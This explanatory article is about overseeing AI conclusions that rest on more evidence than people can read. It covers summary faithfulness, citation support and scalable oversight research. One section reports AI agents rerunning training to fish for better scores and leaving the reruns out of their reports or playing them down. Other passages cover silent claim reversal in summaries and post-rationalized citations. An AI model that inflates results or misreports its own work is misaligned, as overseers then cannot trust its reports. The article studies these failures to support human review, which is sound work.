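# How AI systems can justify actions based on more evidence than people can check

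## What is the problem when nobody can read the evidence?

AI systems built on large language models can search and read far more documents than any person could, and can recommend decisions based on what they find. The people responsible for those decisions are free to look at the evidence but have time to read only a tiny part of it. Research on language models bears on this problem, as does the experience of courts and intelligence agencies, which had too much to read long before they had AI. Philosophers have also asked when it is reasonable to believe something because someone else says so.

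In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer gives an AI system two million company emails and payment records and asks it to look for fraud. The AI recommends suspending one supplier for billing twice for the same deliveries, and attaches a two-page memo that cites twelve documents. The purchasing director has to decide whether to suspend the supplier. At 50 documents an hour, the director could read the twelve cited documents in about 15 minutes, but reading all two million would take one person 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years.

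The two million documents are the *body of evidence*, everything the AI read or searched before it reached its conclusion. The director is the *reviewer*, the person who must accept or reject that conclusion without reading the whole body of evidence. The memo is a *summary*, a short text that stands in for a long one. A *faithful summary* contains only statements its sources support and omits nothing that would change the conclusion. Omissions are much harder to check for than unsupported statements, because the reviewer would have to know about documents that aren't mentioned in the memo. A *citation* links a statement to the document meant to support it.

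The memo is based on a search, and recall and precision measure how well a search went. Suppose 1,000 of the two million documents bear on the supplier's billing, and the AI's search returns 500 documents, 400 of them relevant. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40 percent. *Precision* is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, here 400 out of 500, or 80 percent. The director can estimate precision by reading some of the returned documents, but recall also depends on the 600 relevant documents that the search missed among the other 1,999,500. A search that returned only the twelve documents in the memo, all of them relevant, would have perfect precision but a recall of 1.2 percent.

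### Four doubts about one memo

A director who hesitates over the memo may doubt any of four things: whether each statement matches its source (support), whether the documents shown represent the whole archive (representativeness), whether the AI actually based its conclusion on them (basis), and whether they would justify a suspension if taken at face value (warrant). It is useful to separate these doubts because any one of them can be justified when the others are not.

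Support fails if the AI misreads a payment record and writes that the company paid one invoice twice, when the record contains two invoices with neighbouring numbers for two separate deliveries. The other eleven documents may still be accurate and typical of the archive, the AI may have relied on exactly these twelve, and eleven real double charges may be enough for a suspension. The director can catch this error just by opening the file.

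Now suppose all twelve statements are correct, but the archive also holds several hundred credit notes showing that the supplier returned the money, usually within a week. The AI's search missed them because the supplier issues refunds through a sister company with another name. The AI did rely on the twelve documents, and twelve unrefunded double charges would justify a suspension if they were typical. They are not typical, but the director could not learn that from the twelve documents, however carefully she read them.

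The AI's stated basis for its conclusion can be wrong even when the evidence it presents is accurate. Perhaps the AI singled out this supplier because the supplier's name resembles that of a firm in a famous fraud case, and only then looked for documents that fit. The double billing may still be real, frequent and serious, in which case the director would be right to suspend the supplier. But a director who thinks the AI finds fraud by comparing invoices with deliveries will later trust it with other suppliers too, and the next one it singles out because of its name may be innocent.

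The evidence might still not warrant suspension. Suppose the twelve documents are accurate and typical and the AI did rely on them, but the double charges all date from the month in which the supplier changed its accounting software, and total a few hundred euros. That would justify a phone call, but suspension might stop a production line and ruin a small firm. How much evidence suspension requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would bear it. The director would still have to make that judgment even after reading all two million documents.

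### A shortage of hours

None of the two million documents is hard to understand. The director could check any one of them in a little over a minute, and lacks only the time to check them all. People who worry about supervising AI often have a different problem in mind, in which a machine reasons about something its supervisor can't understand.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested people who lacked either the knowledge or the time to answer questions reliably on their own. Scalable oversight is supervision of AI systems that stays reliable as the systems reach and pass human ability. One group answered specialised exam questions outside their knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer questions about short stories of some 5,000 words, which any educated adult can answer after reading for 15 to 30 minutes. This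 second group had to rely on an AI model to gather what they needed from the text, and they knew it made mistakes. On both tasks, people with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

The result is encouraging, but the trial was small. Each group had five members, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well without help (89 percent on the stories, against 49 percent for the rest). The time shortage was also mild, since five minutes is between a sixth and a third of the time the story required. A director who set aside a full working week for the supplier could read only 2,000 documents, or one in a thousand.

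Some of what the director needs to know is not in any single document. For example, no single email confirms that the supplier never refunded a double charge, because that is a claim about the whole archive. Such a claim can be hard to check even when each email is easy to check. A random sample can put an upper limit on how much was probably missed, and courts that handle very large document collections have worked out what a sample of a given size can establish.

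### Why a program can check a proof but not an accusation

A justification can be too long for people to read and still be checkable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, by Alpöge's account, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which build the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

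Every Lean proof has to pass through a small program, the kernel, which tests it against fixed rules of logic. A kernel can have bugs, so Lean's developers advise people to run important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a bug in one checker will probably be absent from the next. Breitner had just written a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's kernel, and that a second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

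People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives an example in which two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero makes the statement false. Buzzard also notes that OpenAI had recently released 290 theorems with Lean code attached, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For some results, the definitions alone run to thousands of lines. The Riemann hypothesis was easier because its statement was already in Lean's library and experts had vetted it. People had to check only that statement and the definitions it depends on, instead of 17 million lines.

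The purchasing director has nothing comparable, and the four doubts help to explain why. A valid proof stays valid whatever else the library contains, so nobody needs to ask whether its steps are a representative selection, whereas a few credit notes can overturn the inference from double payments to fraud. A proof's validity also doesn't depend on how Claude found it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes verification, where inspection settles the matter and the source adds nothing, from testimony, where a claim's credibility depends partly on who makes it and why. The supplier memo combines the two. The director can verify the twelve citations, but has only the AI's word that the other 1,999,988 documents contain nothing that undermines them.

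Software can do part of the work. A simple program could match every invoice against a delivery note, and its results could be checked repeatedly, like a proof. But no fixed rules determine when a set of emails amounts to fraud. Emails can also contain lies, a problem that doesn't arise when checking algebra.

### Believing what others have checked

One response would be to refuse to act on any evidence that no responsible person has read. The best-known argument against so strict a rule comes from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which predates these AI systems. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, without having the evidence himself. Suppose that person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reason to think A has made the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that B then has good reason to believe the claim, even if B could not carry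 out the inquiry or follow A's account of it. He admits that this is an odd sort of reason, because in his view it is not evidence for the claim. The case for the claim grows no stronger when B learns that A has looked into it. But if B were irrational to believe the claim, people in a complex society would become less rational as the society's knowledge grew, because together they know far more than any one of them could learn.

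Hardwig's main example closely resembles the supplier case. A team of physicists measured the lifespan of certain short-lived particles. They examined more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Their article had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. If nobody may believe what they have not checked, none of the 99 was entitled to believe the result. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or it is the group that knows it.

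Hardwig's argument holds only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence and each person along it has good reasons for relying on the next. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argues that Hardwig doesn't adequately explain how a layperson could get such reasons. Goldman lists five places to look: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, the verdicts of people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. His criticism fits Hardwig's later work, which describes trust in experts as blind, better than it fits the 1985 paper, which allows a layperson to ask around and to refuse deference to an expert who is biased or lying. The director can still use Goldman's list, for example by checking how often auditors confirmed the AI's earlier findings of fraud. Goldman also warns against simply counting how many people agree, since followers who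 repeat whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's credibility. Ten copies of one AI model that all produce the same finding against the supplier would raise the same worry.

In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) objects to a different step. He argues that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim is itself evidence for that claim. On that view, a director who knows the AI's track record does have some indirect evidence against the supplier.

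A more serious difficulty arises when A is a machine. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists accept colleagues' work unchecked because colleagues can be held responsible for fraud or carelessness. Such trust differs from reliance on a tool because it can be betrayed, not merely disappointed. Relying on an instrument is acceptable as long as some trustworthy person understands how it works and answers for it. With many AI applications, nobody understands the workings well enough to do that, and the application cannot answer for itself. By contrast, Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think an AI system may be both an expert and an instrument, and can be a source of epistemic authority and trust.

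The director can leave that dispute open, but Koskinen's point has a practical consequence. If the AI has no reputation to lose, the director has to rely more on evidence of how well it performs, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) rightly adds that users must keep assessing its reliability rather than assume it. The AI's own account of its reasons is weaker support, because an explanation can be shaped to win approval. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a partial remedy: every important delegated choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. In the supplier memo, the AI might write that it would not have recommended suspension if the supplier had refunded the charges within a month. Lumbroso concedes that the AI could make up such a condition, but a test can show that it is false. The director can now look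 for refunds instead of reading two million documents. If the refunds came through a sister company with another name, though, a search under the supplier's own name will miss them again.

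## How faithful are AI summaries of very large bodies of text?

An AI system may search millions of documents, but its language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a hundred words per email, a twentieth of the archive in the supplier case (about 100,000 emails) would come to ten million words. A window of a million tokens would hold less than a tenth of that.

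Systems get around the limit by summarising in steps. They split the text into parts that fit, have the model summarise each part, and join the summaries. If the result is still too long, they repeat the process on it. If each step shortens the text tenfold, four steps reduce ten million words to 1,000, which fits on two pages.

Where a system splits the text matters, because a split can separate a complaint from the reply that settled it. *DTCRS* (2026) describes a system that groups passages by subject, summarises each group, and then groups and summarises the summaries until no further grouping is possible. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) sets out a procedure for parliamentary debates that follows their content. A model summarises each speech, writes one summary each of all the positions, issues, arguments and proposals, and then combines those four summaries into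 one text.

Every summarising step can introduce errors. If a statement has a 0.97 chance of keeping its meaning through one step, and the steps fail independently, its chance of keeping it through four is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. The model must also select the statement at each step. If a fact appears in only one document and the model selects it four times out of five, it has a 0.8⁴ chance of reaching the final summary, or about 0.41, and a chance of about 0.36 of reaching it with its meaning intact. A fact repeated in 20 documents across the archive has 20 chances of being selected at the first step, so it will almost certainly get past that step. Stepwise summaries therefore favour facts that many documents repeat, and are more likely to lose a fact that appears only once, such as in a single email that clears a supplier.

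In practice, errors are correlated. A model that keeps a fact at the first step is more likely to keep it at the second, so a rare fact has a better chance of reaching the final summary than it would if errors were independent. But a model that doesn't see why one credit note matters may overlook the significance of all 20.

When a system summarizes in steps, later steps cannot restore what earlier ones lost unless the system returns to the documents. *ConCise* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions over several rounds of search, derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If Z stands for the detailed facts in one batch of documents, and σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ for successive rewritings of a summary, then I(Z; σ₁) ≥ I(Z; σ₂) ≥ I(Z; σ₃), where I measures how much each version reveals about the facts. The derivation assumes that the system doesn't come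 across the same facts again later. *ConCise* proposes writing a note on each batch once and never rewriting it. This prevents the loss from building up, but the total length of the notes grows with the number of batches. At tenfold compression, the notes on ten million words would run to a million words, far too many for a reviewer to read.

### Invention, distortion and omission

A summary can add something that isn't in its source (invention, which researchers usually call hallucination), change something that is (distortion), or leave out something that matters (omission). Suppose the supplier archive contains this note from an auditor: "The warehouse manager says half the March delivery never arrived. We counted the stock, and all of it is there." A summary that puts the missing goods at €40,000 has invented a figure, and one that reports the whole delivery missing has distorted the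 complaint.

The summary "An auditor recorded the warehouse manager's complaint that half the March delivery never arrived" is true, but it will lead a reader to believe the opposite of what the auditor found. The next step might merge it with a few other sentences into "Staff reported several delivery problems", which is also true. Nothing in the text would then give anyone a reason to look for the stock count.

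Such losses are common in practice. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) tested a system that had to answer 1,540 questions about long conversations from summaries alone. The system got 378 wrong, or 24.5 percent. In 41.3 percent of those errors, the summaries it retrieved lacked the necessary information. In another 28.8 percent, the summary was too general, such as one that replaced "Sweden" with "her home country". One summary recorded that Joanna had recommended a book series to Nate, but not which series.

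The same work examined a component that decides whether the summaries suffice or the system should reopen the original conversation. In the analysis of failures, this component relied on the summaries 106 times, but they contained the answer in only 10 of those cases. An AI may therefore find it as hard as a person does to notice what a summary leaves out. *DTCRS* presents invented details as less of a problem, citing earlier work in which slight hallucinations in the summaries made no significant difference to the answers. The two findings are compatible, because a small invented detail may not affect a given question, but a question that depends on a book title can't be answered if the summary omits it.

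### Checking a summary claim by claim

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to split a summary into separate claims, check each one against the source, and report the share that the source supports. If a memo contains 20 claims and the archive supports 19, the memo scores 95 percent. This method catches inventions and many distortions, but it misses omissions because it checks only claims that appear in the summary. The sentence about the warehouse manager's complaint would score 100 percent, and so would a single true sentence offered as a summary of all ten million words.

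Summarising in steps also makes errors harder to catch. A checker that compares the final 1,000-word summary only with the 10,000-word summary from the step before will miss any error introduced earlier, because the longer summary already contains it. To catch these errors, the checker has to compare the final summary with the original documents.

A test for omissions has to start from the source. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write 6 to 12 questions about a document's main content and then try to answer them from the summary alone. The coverage score is the share of questions it can answer. If it can answer nine out of 12, the summary scores 0.75, and the other three questions show what is missing. In a reverse check, the questions are written from the summary, and the answers found in the summary are compared with those found in the document. On long documents,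 agreement between the coverage scores and human ratings reached 0.738 on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two rankings order the same items and equals 1 when they agree perfectly.

The documents in those tests were at most 27,000 words long. A dozen questions cannot cover everything that matters in an archive, and a model that overlooks the stock count when summarising may overlook it again when writing the questions. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) proposes arranging the questions in levels, so that a summary gets separate results for broad points and for details. This would help expose a memo that reports an accusation correctly but omits the findings about it, but only if someone has written a question about those findings.

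Researchers judge automatic measures by how well they agree with human labels, but people may not label summaries by the rule most benchmarks set, which is that a summary is faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule. They had five language models score each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared the scores with the single label that people had given each summary. If annotators applied the rule, the label should follow the score of the worst sentence. On two benchmarks, it followed the average score more closely, whichever model did the scoring. In the largest, with 20,000 examples, scores from the most accurate of the five models gave a correlation with the human labels of 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the worst sentence.

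The result was weaker on the other two benchmarks, where the average was ahead for three of the five models. A manual check makes the finding more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had marked the same sentence or sentences as unfaithful. An annotator re-read 78 of these sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. A measure may therefore agree closely with human labels partly because it is as lenient as the people who gave them.

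The two standards differ widely for long memos. If each of a memo's 40 sentences has a 97 percent chance of being correct, 97 percent of the sentences will be correct on average, but the chance that the memo contains no errors is only about 30 percent.

### Comparisons with human writers

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The material was long Chinese fiction, scientific papers for a general audience, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks, and EU legal texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it, and ranked the six summaries of each text. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. Several earlier studies found that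 people liked model summaries as much as human ones, or more, but the paper challenges the conclusion that summarization is therefore solved.

These percentages measure overall preference, and the differences in faithfulness were modest. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. So a reviewer who trusts a memo because it reads well is relying on a quality that the better models have even when their summaries are less faithful. Four automatic fact-checking methods also gave the human summaries higher scores, and the models did worse on claims that required reasoning or synthesis. This matters for an archive search because a finding such as "this supplier bills twice" is a synthesis of many documents.

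The disagreement with earlier work is partly about what counts as an error. A human writer may add a correct explanation that isn't in the source, which counts as a hallucination if the summary is checked only against the source. On the science texts, human summaries scored below the models' average on such a test, but their scores recovered once the checkers could use outside knowledge. Even if it is true that double billing often follows a change of software, a strictly faithful summary of the supplier archive would still omit that remark or mark it as the AI's own addition, because the director might otherwise think that someone in the archive had written it.

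Liu and colleagues gave the models a plain prompt and no search tools, and newer models have since appeared. The human summaries' lead grew when the researchers repeated the comparison using newly written ones that the models could not have seen in training.

Long fiction is a harder test of whether a model can keep track of a text. *LongNovel* (2026) measures how well models detect errors in summaries of novels, not how often summaries contain them. Each of its 600 test items pairs a summary with a stretch of fiction of roughly 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain errors, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent. Models made some of these errors while summarizing in the ordinary way and introduced others when instructed to corrupt a human summary.

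| Model | Accuracy at 16,000 tokens | Accuracy at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 83.0% |

Most models did worse on longer texts, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better, so the decline isn't inevitable. The longest category has only 100 items, which leaves a wide margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 95 percent confidence interval there runs from 58 to 76 percent. The benchmark's eight error types don't include omissions, and some models rejected accurate summaries for leaving out minor details.

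The scores may also be out of date, because AI checkers are improving quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on research papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30 percent of the errors. About 18 months later, the best models of February 2026 found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent in a test set of papers with one error each. However, the 99 percent doesn't account for false alarms, and a paper is far smaller than an archive.

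### False claims that a summary should repeat

An investigator often needs a summary to report a false statement exactly as it appears in the source. If a supplier's safety sheet describes a toxic solvent as harmless, that false description is evidence, and a model that corrected it without saying so would leave the evidence out of the summary.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of short documents to test for this. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the central claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one version and contradicts it in the other. Both present the claim as the finding of a large study. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise the documents. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate disclaimer. Their main measure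 is the faithfulness rate on documents that agree with what models have learned minus the rate on documents that contradict it.

Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, and summarised only 66.7 percent of the contrary documents faithfully. But the gap includes both failures that readers can see, such as refusals, and failures they can't, such as silently reversed claims. On sensitive topics such as health misinformation, Claude mostly failed by refusing the task (46.6 percent of cases) and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent. Tulu-3 70B, an open-weight model, silently reversed it in 46.9 percent.

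The figure for Tulu had been 6.2 percent before direct preference optimisation, a stage of training in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one labelled better than the other. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that a faithful summary of a harmful claim is often labelled the worse answer in these pairs. Asking models to reason before they summarised didn't reliably help, and for Llama-3.1 70B it widened the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

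For most of the supplier archive, the risk is probably small, because a model has no prior bias about whether somebody paid a particular invoice. When the documents concerned political, historical or unsettled scientific questions, every model reported at least 86.6 percent of the claims faithfully under the plain prompt. Where the problem does arise, stepwise summarising can make it worse. A person who asks for one summary will notice if the model refuses, but nobody will notice a refusal if software joins thousands of partial summaries and skips the ones that failed.

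### Where the figure of 1.47 percent comes from

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarisation, says published hallucination rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. The lowest figure matches the rate in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which also reported an omission rate of 3.45 percent. In each of the study's 18 experiments, a model wrote notes on 25 primary care consultations, making 450 notes in all. Fifty doctors helped check the notes. Two reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

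The two rates have different denominators. The doctors found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47 percent), and relevant information missing from the notes in 1,712 of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45 percent). The second total includes sentences of no medical interest, so the share of relevant information that was left out must have been higher than 3.45 percent.

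The average AI-written note contained 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment, and found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions. That is about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three notes. By comparison, Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that the average human-written note contains at least one error and four omissions.

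The headline rates also combine results from good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total across all 450 notes. An experiment without the extra step produced nine. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47 with the extra step. One small comparison cannot show that intermediate steps always do harm, but it is evidence against the assumption that smaller steps are safer. The transcripts averaged only about 110 sentences, so the rates are weak evidence of how faithful a summary would be for an archive that needs four or five rounds of summarising.

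Error rates are higher when counted per summary than per sentence, because one bad sentence is enough to count the whole summary. If the errors in the clinical notes fell at random, a rate of 1.47 percent per sentence would put at least one in about 35 percent of notes. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which counts per summary, reports at least one hallucination in 70.3 percent of 192 dialogue summaries. Rates also depend on what counts as an error. In the dialogue study, 73.4 percent of summaries missed some of the conversation, but the researchers call this standard harsh, since no summary is meant to include every detail.

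### Agents' reports on their own work

An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, usually finishes with a report on what it did. This report is also a summary, based on the agent's own record of commands, results and abandoned attempts, which may be far too long for anyone to read.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared such reports with the underlying work. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable's method produced no improvement.

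Both reports made the work look better than it was. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns there as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but its report mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol's report didn't mention its reruns. Both reports also gave long explanations of mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods the agents had drawn on.

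Owen and Bye write that the reports "weren't directly untrue". The reported scores came from real runs, so a claim-by-claim check might have passed much of the reports. But the missing information can still make a large difference. If a useless method is run ten times and the scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best run will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Readers who are told only about that run will see an improvement, which they would recognize as noise if they were told about all ten.

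Epoch AI tested only a few agents on one task, and it remains unclear whether the agents meant to deceive. Other evidence suggests that the problem is wider. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents and concluded that checks of the final manuscript have limits. For reruns at least, a simple safeguard is to have the computer that executes the training runs count them, and to include the count in the report whether or not the agent mentions it.

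## Do citations support the claims, and do they show what the answer rests on?

Citations let a reviewer check a summary without reading everything behind it. The director in the supplier case can open any of the twelve cited documents and compare it with the memo. This tests *citation support*, which is whether the source backs the statement attached to it, but not *citation faithfulness*, which is whether the AI used the source to reach the statement. An AI could settle on the supplier first and look for a suitable invoice afterwards, which researchers call *post-rationalization*. The invoice would still record a double charge, so the director would find that it supports the memo.

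### Working links, unsupported claims

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web at length and write a report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC (2026) gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 language models. A program picked out each cited sentence, fetched the linked page and recorded whether the link worked. An AI grader then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

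For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94 percent of the links worked. Among the 11 frontier models, between 81 and 96 percent of the cited pages were on topic. But the share of claims the pages supported ranged from only 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, and 94 percent of its pages were on topic, yet they supported only 48 percent of its claims. A reader who only checks that a link opens a page on the right topic will miss most of these errors.

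Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching an agent could do, by limiting its tool calls (requests to an outside program such as a search engine). The share of claims that the cited page supported fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
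| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper gives the average drop as about 42 percent, but this is in percentage points, since it is the mean of 62 and 22. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell 79 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 fell 28 percent. Over the same range, at least 92 percent of links worked and at least 92 percent of pages were on topic.

The paper gives no sample sizes for this test, and some may be small. For example, a score of 78.6 percent could come from 11 supported claims out of 14. GPT-5.4's low score at 150 calls is more reliable, because 99.2 percent of its links worked in that run, which requires at least 118 links. Accuracy also declined unevenly. GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, while Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed after 50.

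### What the grader had in front of it

Such scores depend on how much of each page the grader reads. If the grader receives only the first 5,000 characters of a 40,000-character page, a claim taken from the end will look unsupported. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, when the grader judged their topic. They don't mention cutting pages when it judged facts, so cut-off text probably doesn't explain the low scores, although they never state that the grader saw whole pages.

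Two of their rules lowered the scores. A claim counted as unsupported if the grader was uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the writer didn't mean it to cover.

AI graders also make mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team planted errors in about 60 percent of a long report's claims, then had eight AI models judge 624 pairs of claims and citations that a person had reviewed. The source supported the claim in only 18.4 percent of the pairs, or about 115. The graders' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for the pairs a grader accepts, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. A grader with precision and recall of 0.75 would accept about 86 of the 115 good citations and 29 bad ones. Graders with similar F1 scores differed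 in whether they were too lenient or too strict, so a comparison between two search depths under a single grader is more trustworthy than any one percentage.

Software can make mistakes even when checking only whether a source exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46 percent of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from the databases it searched.

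An experiment that used no web pages had a similar result. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten scientific documents for each question, some of them irrelevant. The organisers had marked as relevant 90 percent of the documents GPT-5.5 cited and all of those Claude cited, but the cited documents supported only 42 percent of GPT-5.5's claims and 53 percent of Claude's. All ten documents together supported only 56 and 55 percent. A system built on Gemma 4, a much smaller model, reached 74 percent. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the frontier models wrote mainly from what they had learned in training. However, the test had only 47 questions and a single AI grader, whose judgments nobody had compared with human ones. The prompt also asked for a synthesis, which encourages statements that no single document contains.

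Support depends partly on how much of each source the writing model receives. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write cited briefs for 63 research questions. The sources supported 45 percent of its cited claims when it received 400 characters of each source its search had found, and 58 percent when it received 1,500. Giving it the right papers instead of the ones it had found made no difference at 1,500 characters. Shorter excerpts might explain part of the decline in long searches, if agents keep less of each page as they collect more pages.

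### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

Many research systems divide the work among several AI agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find which agent introduced a citation error. They compare each agent's output with the material that agent received, rather than with hundreds of original pages.

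Their method distinguishes four errors. Suppose an orchestrator receives two notes, one with a citation and one without, and writes a sentence about a double charge. If neither note supports the sentence, it is a hallucination. If only the uncited note supports it, the error is reliance on uncited input. If the cited note supports it but the orchestrator drops the citation, the output is uncited. If the sentence needs two sources but cites only one, its citations are insufficient. Only hallucination is an error in the content. In the other cases, the sentence may well be true, but the reader can't trace it.

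Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three leading open-source systems, using 20 research tasks and up to about 200 sentences per agent. Combining documents is evidently much harder than condensing one. Agents that condensed one document at a time did best, with error rates between 0.9 and 14.9 percent. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made errors in 62 percent of sentences, and the researcher in 71 percent.

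Citations supported 59 percent of the sentences that needed them in the finished AI-Q reports, 29 percent in MS-Agent's and 7 percent in TrajectoryKit's. Cut-off or changed web pages didn't affect these figures, because the researchers used the page text that each system had logged. Unlike the PwC researchers, they counted a missing citation as a failure.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, even though only 31 percent of the sentences sampled from the orchestrator contained a mistake. The tracing procedure helps explain this. It works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent that fails the comparison, so if the orchestrator made a mistake in a sentence, the procedure misses any earlier mistake in it. It also counts the use of an uncited note as the orchestrator's error, even though the researcher left out the citation. About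 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, compared with 95 percent in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator often cited sources for statistics it had invented.

To test the method, two people independently labelled each of 50 AI-Q sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final human label in 76 percent of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two people. That is good enough to show a developer where to look, but about one verdict in four may be wrong.

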